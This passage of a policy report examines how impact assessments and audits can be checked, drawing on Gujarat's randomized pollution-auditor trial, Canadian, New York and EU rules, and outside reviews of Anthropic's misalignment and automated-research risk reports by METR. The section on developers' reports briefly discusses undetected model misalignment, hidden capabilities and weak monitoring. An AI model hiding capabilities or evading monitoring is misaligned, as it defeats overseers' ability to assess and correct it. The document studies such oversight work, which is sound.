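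They propose shortening the statements and spending more effort on what happens afterwards. They would leave water and air pollution to the agencies that issue the permits where other laws already limit it. For each part of the environment that an assessment does cover, the developer would pay a yearly charge for as long as the impact needed managing, even after the project had closed. The money would pay for agencies to manage the impacts and for a public store of environmental data.

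Such a charge would end the shortage of funds that Joyner described, but it would also give developers a new reason to leave awkward subjects out of the assessment. Bond and colleagues reply that officials would still make the final decision about what it covers, and that opponents could challenge an omission in court. They acknowledge that the agencies often lack the resources to do their current work properly.

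## Who chooses and pays the auditor: the Gujarat pollution experiment

The auditors who measure a factory's pollution often work for the factory, just as the consultants who write environmental impact statements usually work for the developer. But an auditor's measurements are easier to check than a consultant's forecast, because someone else can go to the same chimney and measure again. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomized trial in India with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's regulator. They used repeat measurements to test whether auditors report more honestly when the firms they audit no longer choose and pay them.

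### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered yearly audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gas, and reported to the Board. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. Among other safeguards, the court barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the Board ban auditors who filed false reports.

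Before the trial, regulators, auditors and plant owners all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

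### Four changes for half the plants

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew how likely these *backchecks* were, but the colleges did not announce their visits.

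In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of that year, the colleges also did backchecks at some plants under the old system. The auditors there had no warning and the Board never saw the results, so these readings show how ordinary audits compared with actual pollution. When choosing these plants, the researchers favoured those whose auditors also worked under the new system, so the sample may not represent all plants under the old system.

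### Readings just below the limit

The law allowed 150 milligrams of fine particles per cubic metre of chimney gas. At plants under the old system, the auditors and the colleges found very different amounts:

| Particle reading | Auditors | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| Further below it | 20% | 22% |

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the backchecks did not. A cluster alone would not prove fraud. To save money, plants might cut pollution only as far as the law requires, or officials might have set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. But in either case, the backchecks would have clustered below the limit too.

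Plants knew their audit dates in advance, but running more cleanly on those days would not explain why the colleges found more very low readings than the auditors did. Invented readings would explain it, because an auditor who makes up a number has no reason to make it especially low when anything under the limit satisfies the client. Plants under the new system also knew their audit dates, and their auditors reported far more violations.

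Across all the air and water pollutants, the published regression implies roughly these shares of readings within the legal limits:

| | Auditors | Backchecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

Under the old system, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. About 44% of the backchecks were over the limit, so auditors were hiding roughly two-thirds of the violations. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23.4 percentage points (95% interval about 16 to 31), or 81%. This estimate is a difference-in-differences, so it accounts for any difference in actual pollution between the two groups of plants.

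Some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backcheck readings.

### The same firms under both systems

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system. The difference across all firms was 15 points, so the new system cannot have produced better reports only by attracting more honest auditors.

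This comparison is also evidence against the idea that auditors became more honest simply because they were earning more, or because they knew researchers were studying them. Either would have affected a firm's work at all its plants. A firm could have sent its most careful staff to the plants where it expected backchecks, but that would also be a response to the new incentives.

The evidence is weaker when the researchers compare the same firm's readings with the backchecks, because far fewer readings have a backcheck. The firms still appeared more accurate under the new system, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.12).

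There was also some sign of interference between the groups. Audit firms reported more accurately at ordinary plants after a recent backcheck at one of them, perhaps because the firms realized someone might check those readings too. If so, the trial slightly underestimates how much the new system improved reporting.

### Cleaner water from the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. It included plants that had not filed an audit report, about three in ten each year. Leaving them out would have biased the results if the worst polluters were the least likely to file.

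Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.40). Most of the fall was in water pollution; the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. One measure of water pollution is how much oxygen microbes use as they break down the waste. At plants whose waste water received no further treatment, 0.21 standard deviations of this measure is about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

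The size of the estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11. They think the extreme readings are real, because those plants had polluted heavily before and other samples from them were also far above average.

Despite the lower pollution, the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The reduction came from plants far above the limits, probably because accurate audits gave them a strong reason to clean up but gave other plants very little. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's utilities made up over 70% of the Board's responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but under 10% of its responses to readings less than 1.5 times the limit.

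Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and leave out some of the plants' costs of reducing pollution.

### Why the results belong to the whole package

The trial cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because plants under the new system got all of them. Testing each separately would have required many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still attract business, even with occasional backchecks. With higher fees but no checks, auditors could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

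The accuracy bonus began a year after the rest of the new system, which provides some separate evidence about its effect. Reported pollution had been falling at plants under the new system, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump at the other plants. This is consistent with the bonus making auditors more honest, but the researchers did not randomize the bonus. They had also used the first year's readings to show auditors how the accuracy score worked, and learning their scores might have changed the auditors' behaviour even without extra pay.

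The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the colleges and auditors might have started colluding if it had run longer.

The larger obstacle to applying these results to impact assessments is that the auditors measured current pollution, while impact assessments predict future harm. Duflo and colleagues see the same conflict of interest in India's environmental impact assessments, and quote a former environment minister's complaint that "the person who is putting up the project will be preparing the report". Assigning consultants by lot would reduce that conflict. But nobody can backcheck a forecast ten days later, and an honest consultant can still be wrong about a river twenty years from now. A second team could make its own forecast, but a disagreement would not show which team was right. A regulator could withhold part of the fee until the outcome was known,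 but for slow harms the consultants might wait decades to be paid in full.

### What Gujarat adopted, and what it left out

The Board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the trial. The reform did not begin until January 2015 because the High Court, which had created the audit scheme, had to approve any changes. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial.

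J-PAL's announcement at the time, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, said the new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work. But 3ie found that, as of 2019, officials were still only reading the audit reports and nobody was repeating measurements at the plants. The officials did not explain why, but 3ie suggests the Board may have lacked money or staff, or existing auditors may have used their influence against the checks.

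The trial did not test this reduced version, so the 80% fall in false reports may not apply to it. Under that version, a plant can no longer choose a lenient auditor, but it can still bribe the one it is assigned, and the auditor has less reason to refuse if nobody will repeat the readings.

Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but changed nothing. Neither state had a system of outside auditors to reform.

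India issued national rules on environmental audits in August 2025. The rules require random assignment of auditors, but they also list audits assigned by the project's proponent among auditors' duties (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). They leave fees to later guidelines. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. By June 2026 the environment minister was promoting outside audits as a way to curb illegal mining, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

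Critics have focused on secrecy and on the power of officials. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article on the legal blog Law and Other Things, objects that the rules do not require anyone to publish audit reports. It suggests letting an auditor's findings stand unless there is evidence of an error or a conflict of interest, or having regulators review a random subset. In Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, Nivit Kumar Yadav of the Centre for Science and Environment, a research group in New Delhi, warns that audits could become a formality if the public cannot see the findings.

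### What a second team could measure about an AI system

A regulator could also assign assessors to AI systems at random and pay them a fixed fee from a levy on developers, so that developers could not pick a lenient assessor. As in Gujarat, a fee below the cost of the necessary tests would be a warning sign.

But there are far fewer leading AI developers than factories in Gujarat. A single developer could provide much of an assessor's income from other work, such as consulting, so assigning assessors at random would not by itself make them independent. Assessors may also need months to understand a complicated system. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should perhaps last longer than a year where it takes a lot of work to learn about a client, as in financial auditing.

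Repeat measurements are possible only if someone else can measure the same outcome. Suppose an assessor reports that a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 2% of medical questions. A second team can ask the chatbot a new sample of questions through ordinary accounts, without telling the developer. Like an unannounced visit to a plant, this could reveal that the developer gave the assessor a safer version than the public gets. The developer would have to keep the public version unchanged between the two tests, or at least record any changes.

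A claim that the chatbot has not made its users lonelier is much harder to check. A second team could repeat the loneliness questionnaire and confirm the users' scores, but that would not show how lonely they would have been without the chatbot. The auditors in Gujarat could check compliance without estimating what the air would have been like without the plant, because the law limited what came out of the chimney.

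To check an estimated effect, a second team would have to reanalyse the original data or run another trial, and two honestly run trials can disagree by chance. If researchers repeated the trial of a two-week break from AI assistants, with the same number of people and the same true effect, the new estimate would differ from the original estimate of 0.10 standard deviations by more than 0.06 about a third of the time. A bonus for matching the other team's result would depend largely on luck. Chance also affected Gujarat's accuracy scores, but they averaged readings of several pollutants, whereas an AI product might be tested in only one trial.

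Paying for accuracy could also draw attention away from harms that are hard to measure. An assessor whose bonus depends on accurately measuring the rate of dangerous answers has little reason to study whether users are gradually losing touch with their friends.

Looking for readings just below a limit requires a numerical limit and many comparable reports. If the law allowed automated benefit decisions an error rate of up to 5%, and three-quarters of several hundred audits reported rates between 4% and 5%, a regulator would know to check those audits first. Harms such as loneliness or lost entry-level jobs have no obvious numerical limit like Gujarat's 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a dozen reports would be too few to reveal a pattern.

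Accurate reports would also need to have consequences. The plants that cleaned up in Gujarat were mainly those that could lose their electricity supply because of their readings. A developer has less reason to fix a problem that an assessor finds if no regulator can restrict the product and no customer sees the report.

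## Impact assessments written by those who build or use AI systems

Most assessments of AI systems consist of answers to a questionnaire, a comparison of selection rates or a written argument, and few contain anything as easy to check as the chimney readings in Gujarat. The organisation that built the system or wants to use it usually writes the assessment or pays for it. Canada, New York City and the European Union have adopted rules that require some form of assessment, and leading developers publish reports on the dangers of their own models.

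### How Canada scores a system

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for software that will make or support decisions about people, such as whether they qualify for a benefit. The requirement took effect in April 2019, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the official in charge of the programme must complete the assessment and release the final results before the system goes into use, so the system's proponent writes the assessment.

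The assessment is an online questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide dated May 2026, describes 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The risk questions carry these points:

| Subject | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
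| Total | 65 | 169 |

The total, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's impact level. Level I, "little to no impact", covers totals up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV up to 100%. Higher levels have stricter requirements for peer review and human involvement in decisions. If a department's answers about safeguards earn at least 80% of the 77 points available, the risk score falls by 15%.

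Suppose a system has 48 risk points, or 28%, which puts it at Level II. It stays there with 61 points for safeguards, but a 62nd point reduces its risk score to 48 × 0.85 = 40.8, or 24%, and moves it to Level I, where the directive requires less. One more point for existing safeguards can therefore mean that a department doesn't have to add others.

The level is also a poor forecast of harm. A system with the worst possible answers to all 20 questions about impact would reach only 31%, or Level II, if it scored zero on all the other questions. A real system is unlikely to score so unevenly, but the calculation shows how much the level depends on other matters, such as the security classification of the data.

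Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a measure it isn't sure about. But it makes the risk score less cautious, because a department that never checked whether its system will affect people with disabilities may get a lower score than one that found it will.

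### An assessment from Employment Insurance

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of a machine-learning tool for managing the Employment Insurance workload. Using an earlier version of the questionnaire, the department gave the tool 30 points for risk and 29 for safeguards. The safeguards score was too low to reduce the risk score, so the final score stayed at 30, which is Level I. At that level, the directive required no peer review and no notice to the people affected. On the current scale, 30 points would be 18%, which is also Level I.

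Some of the department's statements are precise enough to check. It says officers recalculate a file if the client asks about it, so an auditor could take a hundred such inquiries and count how many led to a recalculation. It also says the process gives priority to active claims, which an auditor could confirm from the dates when officers handled each file. But the department adds that this allows an "efficient allocation of resources", which nobody can prove or disprove without a figure for efficiency. An auditor could also confirm that a separate branch reviews contentious issues, but not that these reviews "ensure accuracy and fairness" unless someone first defines how to measure fairness.

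None of these statements predicts how many people will be paid too little or too late because of the tool. Recalculating files on request helps only the claimants who ask. If the department gives no notice, as Level I permits, claimants have less reason to suspect that software has sorted their files.

Officers could look for underpayments by recalculating a random sample of the files that the tool gave low priority. If 20 out of 500 claimants were underpaid, the error rate would be 4%. To find the tool's effect, officers would have to compare that rate with the rate under the previous way of sorting files, which must have missed some underpayments too. If the previous rate would have been 6%, the tool reduced the error rate.

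The Treasury Board Secretariat oversees departments' compliance, and departments must be ready to produce evidence for their answers on request. They must also monitor outcomes and update the assessment on a schedule or when the system changes. But the guide includes no instruction to count how many of the earlier answers proved right. A consultation draft of the *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges.

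### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires published figures, which makes its assessments easier to check than Canada's. The law, enforced since July 2023, lets employers use certain software to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor must not have helped to build or use the software, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the trial.

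The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and for racial and ethnic groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 300 of the men and 240 of the women for interview. The impact ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.80. Whether the tool has harmed women depends on whom the recruiters would have selected without it:

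| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 300 | 240 | 0.80 |
| Without it, if recruiters are more biased than the tool | 300 | 200 | 0.67 |
| Without it, if recruiters are less biased than the tool | 300 | 290 | 0.97 |

With the tool, 40 more women get an interview if the recruiters are more biased, and 50 fewer do if they are less biased. The audit result would be 0.80 in both cases.

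Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. A missing audit therefore doesn't show whether an employer has broken the law, and the paper is named after this difficulty. The share of employers covered by the law that had published an audit could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 used such tools, to 100%, if only the 18 did.

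Nearly all the audits researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8, a threshold commonly used as a rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been that even-handed, but an employer with a worse result could stop using the tool, or decide the law did not apply and publish nothing. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to the tools employers use.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city had found one.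 Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list other failings, including inconsistent handling of complaints and little enforcement on the department's own initiative. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Waiting for complaints is a weak way to enforce this law because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them, and an employer that illegally fails to tell them makes a complaint less likely. The Comptroller's review, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, shows how much a second check can find. But the review checked compliance with the law and did not measure whether the software had kept anyone from getting a job.

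### The European Union's fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess the impact of certain high-risk AI systems before first using them. It applies to public bodies, to private firms that provide public services, and to banks and insurers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, and whom it is likely to affect. They must also set out the specific risks of harm to those people, how humans will oversee the system, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

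The organisation then sends the results to a national regulator on a standard form. The regulator does not have to approve the assessment before the organisation uses the system. Public authorities, but not banks and insurers, must also enter a summary in an EU database. Part of the database is closed to the public to protect police and migration work.

The Act requires an assessment to cover the risks of harm, but not their probability or a comparison with how the organisation made the same decisions before. An assessor could therefore comply with statements as vague as those that environmental auditors had to set aside. The Act also lets organisations reuse an earlier assessment, or one written by the system's developer, in similar cases. This is risky because judges in different places responded differently to the same risk score in the American bail trials.

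Under the Act's original timetable, the duty was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems until December 2027 at the latest. Even without a postponement, the duty would have applied for only four months by December 2026, which is too short a time to compare assessments with what later happened to people.

### Developers' reports on catastrophic risk

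Developers' reports on their most capable models deal with much larger and rarer harms. Anthropic publishes risk reports under a safety policy that it wrote and can change. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) notes that the company had updated two of the policy's thresholds since the previous report, one for automated AI research and the other for biological and chemical weapons.

A large part of the report concerns *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic presents its case as eight claims. It argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that they are very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned without anyone noticing, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment.

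A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a developer's low estimate of the risk is right. If the developer puts the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000 and the true figure is 1 in 100, there is still a 99% chance that no catastrophe happens that year. Reviewers therefore have to examine the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments. In May 2026, it examined the company's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but agreed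 because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

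They judged the risk to be low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. A model's inability to do catastrophic damage in July offers little reassurance about a more capable successor, even if the developer keeps every safeguard in place.

By November, METR had studied much more of Anthropic's internal information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Reviewers can check whether a model has crossed a threshold before any harm occurs, although in this case even extensive access did not settle the question.

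### What outside evaluators may see and publish

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and its comments did not change their conclusions, but readers had to rely on METR's account for this.

Evaluators have since obtained better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

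Even without a veto, a company can redact much of the evidence in an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that important evidence was missing. Readers now have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement because METR did not build the models, but outsiders still cannot repeat the analysis.

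In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms at OpenAI are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. The details below about OpenAI come mostly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

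| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed areas of work; staff whom OpenAI has approved for interviews | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Limits on publication | Some redactions, no veto | Redactions of confidential information | Redactions of non-public information; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

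Apollo Research may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal, according to its terms as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Transluce will likewise report what access it requested and did not get. Readers can learn from these disclosures how much information is missing, but not what it would have shown, as with a count of the people who dropped out of a trial.

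Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, only computing, equipment and a place to work. But OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for more access. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal models, which are the models the public knows least about. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.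 Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators are well chosen but that the arrangement breaks Altman's promise. Goodfire's part looks to him like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

### Are the reported impacts close to the harm?

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues that regulators, companies and experts together decide what counts as an impact, rather than assessors simply discovering it. They may choose something that an organisation can easily measure and report, and this can differ greatly from the harm it is meant to represent. An impact ratio, for instance, does not measure how long rejected applicants stayed unemployed or whether they lost their homes.

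The Dutch benefits scandal shows how much harm an impact assessment can miss. An assessor could have reported the fraud model's error rate precisely without mentioning that officials reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a missing signature. Parents who had received such a demand would have known to include it. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues want the people who are harmed to have a say in what assessors count as an impact.

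Substitute measures of harm are hard to avoid, however. Gujarat's legal limit on particles in chimney gas is a substitute for measuring the illnesses they cause, and a reasonable one because medical researchers have studied how breathing particles affects health. To justify an impact ratio or a Canadian risk score in the same way, researchers would have to show that systems with worse results do more harm. No study has compared AI impact assessments with harm measured later, so nobody knows how well the assessments predict it.

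Andrew Selbst, who had proposed impact assessments for predictive policing, wrote the best-known defence of them, *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). Selbst accepts that companies will try to turn assessments into a formality, but gives two reasons to require them anyway, neither of which depends on accurate predictions. Assessments make a company consider possible harms while it can still change the design, and they leave a record of its decisions and tests. Regulators often know too little about a new technology to write detailed rules for it, and they can learn from these records even when some companies cooperate half-heartedly.

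The outside reviews support the argument about records. METR could find the miscounted survey answer only because Anthropic had written down its evidence, and the Comptroller could compare companies' conduct with specific duties because Local Law 144 had created them. But the records must also reach somebody with a reason to look for mistakes. Regulators can't learn from a file that only the company reads, though it may help the company's engineers.

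There is less evidence that assessments make organisations think more carefully about their systems. Canadian departments should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, but they only have to publish the final results. If they published both versions, researchers could see how the departments' plans had changed. Researchers still could not tell which changes the questionnaire had prompted, because a department might have made the same ones without it.

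## A release planned so that a rare harm can be detected

A company and a regulator could measure the harm a release causes if they agreed on a comparison group beforehand. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to remember past conversations and message users unprompted. A regulator worries that this feature could lead more users to need hospital treatment for self-harm. The chatbot has 20 million users in the regulator's country, and 10 in every 100,000 of them would need such treatment in an ordinary year. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

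The regulator wants to be able to detect a 20% rise, from 10 to 12 per 100,000. At the higher rate, hospitals would treat 2,400 users each year instead of 2,000. The additional 400 would be spread over all the country's hospitals, so no single doctor would probably notice the increase.

### How many users the study needs

Researchers count rare events per *person-year*, which is one person followed for one year. If chance decides which users get the feature, a standard formula gives the number of person-years needed in each group. Researchers used it, for instance, to plan a trial of water treatment in rural Ethiopia, *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children*:

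person-years in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₀ + λ₁) ÷ (λ₁ − λ₀)²

Here λ₀ is the yearly rate without the feature and λ₁ the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance test, and the 0.84 to a statistical power of 80%. In this case,

2.8² × (0.00010 + 0.00012) ÷ 0.00002² ≈ 4.3 million.

With 4.3 million person-years in each group, a researcher should expect about 430 hospital treatments without the feature and 516 with it. Chance typically moves the difference by about 31 in either direction. The expected difference of 86 is 2.8 times as large, so the study would distinguish it from chance four times in five.

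By comparison, the French trial of personal conversations with AI ran for 28 days with about 12,000 participants, or less than 1,000 person-years. At this base rate, a researcher would expect 0.1 hospital treatments during the trial.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the plan | Person-years in each group |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3 million |
| The rise is 50% instead of 20% | 0.8 million |
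| The base rate is 100 per 100,000 instead of 10 | 0.43 million |
| The significance threshold is 0.5% instead of 5% | 7.3 million |
| Only half of those offered the feature use it | 16.5 million |

If only half the users take up the feature and it harms nobody else, the rate in the whole group rises from 10 to 11 instead of 12. J-PAL's *Power calculations* gives the rule of thumb that a study with half take-up needs four times the sample. Here the factor is 3.8, because a smaller rise also means slightly fewer cases and so slightly less chance variation. The two groups together would need 33 million person-years, or about 20 months with all 20 million users taking part.

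The company could avoid most of this dilution by randomly assigning users to get access or see a waiting list only when they try to switch the feature on. Nearly all of those given access would then use it. If 10 million people tried to switch it on, the study would be large enough, since 8.6 million would be enough for one year. The result would apply to people who want the feature, who are the people it is most likely to affect.

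A study of this size could still miss some harm. If the study found exactly the same rate in both groups, the 95% interval would still include a rise of up to about 13%, which is more than 250 additional hospital treatments a year among 20 million users. The formula also treats twelve people followed for a month the same as one person followed for a year. A five-month study of all 20 million users would therefore supply enough person-years, but it could not detect a harm that takes a year to develop.

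### Randomizing users, regions or encouragement

Randomizing individual users gives the most precise estimate for a given number of people. But it allows interference, where users in one group affect users in the other. For instance, a teenager with the feature might draw a friend in the comparison group into the same dark conversations.

The company could instead switch the feature on for everyone in some regions and nobody in others. The friends would then usually be in the same group. The cost is that rates of self-harm differ between regions for many other reasons, so a hundred thousand users in one region tell a researcher less than a hundred thousand scattered across the country. The required sample grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

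1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of people per region and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two people in the same region. With 100,000 users per region and r = 0.00001, the design effect is 1 + 99,999 × 0.00001 ≈ 2. Each group then needs 8.6 million person-years, or about 86 regions for a year.

Even a correlation of 0.00001 doubles the sample here, because the regional differences add as much variation as chance does. With an event this rare, that correlation means the true yearly rate typically differs between regions by about 3 per 100,000. A region with 100,000 users would have about ten cases a year, and chance alone would move that count by about three. In a J-PAL example with groups of only 50 people, a correlation of 0.07 roughly quadruples the sample.

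Adding users to each region helps little. With this correlation, a region with a million users provides about as much information as 91,000 independent people, and no region can provide more than 100,000 people would. A study with fewer than 43 regions in each group would therefore have too little statistical power, however many people lived in them. Researchers could reduce the problem by using hospital records from earlier years to pair regions with similar rates, or by measuring how much each region's rate has changed over time.

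Counting only users would still leave out friends and relatives who don't use the chatbot. Researchers could include them by counting every resident's hospital treatments. But if half the residents are users and the others are unaffected, the rise among all residents is only 10%. With 200,000 residents per region, the design effect is 3, and each group needs nearly 50 million person-years. The country has 40 million people.

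In an *encouragement design*, everybody can use the feature, but a random half of users get a message recommending it. J-PAL suggests this for cases where withholding a programme would be a concern. Suppose 30% of users take up the feature without the message and 50% with it. The expected rates are then 10.6 and 11.0 per 100,000, and the study needs about 106 million person-years in each group:

| Design | Person-years in each group | With 20 million users |
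|---|---|---|
| Randomize users, all of whom use the feature | 4.3 million | 5 months |
| Randomize users, half of whom use it | 16.5 million | 20 months |
| Randomize regions of 100,000 users, all of whom use it | 8.6 million | A year in about 170 of 200 regions |
| Randomize a message that raises use from 30% to 50% | 106 million | Nearly 11 years |

Encouraging people to use the feature is therefore useful for studying common outcomes such as loneliness, but it could not detect this rare harm unless the message were extremely persuasive. It would also estimate the effect only on people whom a message can persuade, which probably excludes those who talk to a chatbot every night, because they would use the feature anyway. Urging people to use a feature that might lead them to harm themselves is also not obviously kinder than making them wait for it.

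### Hospital records and consent

The company knows who has the feature, but only the health service has records of who was treated for self-harm. The company could send the national statistics office each user's name, date of birth and group, and the health service could send its records. The office would match them and report only the number of people treated in each group. Nobody would have to read users' conversations, and neither the company nor the regulator would learn which users had been to hospital.

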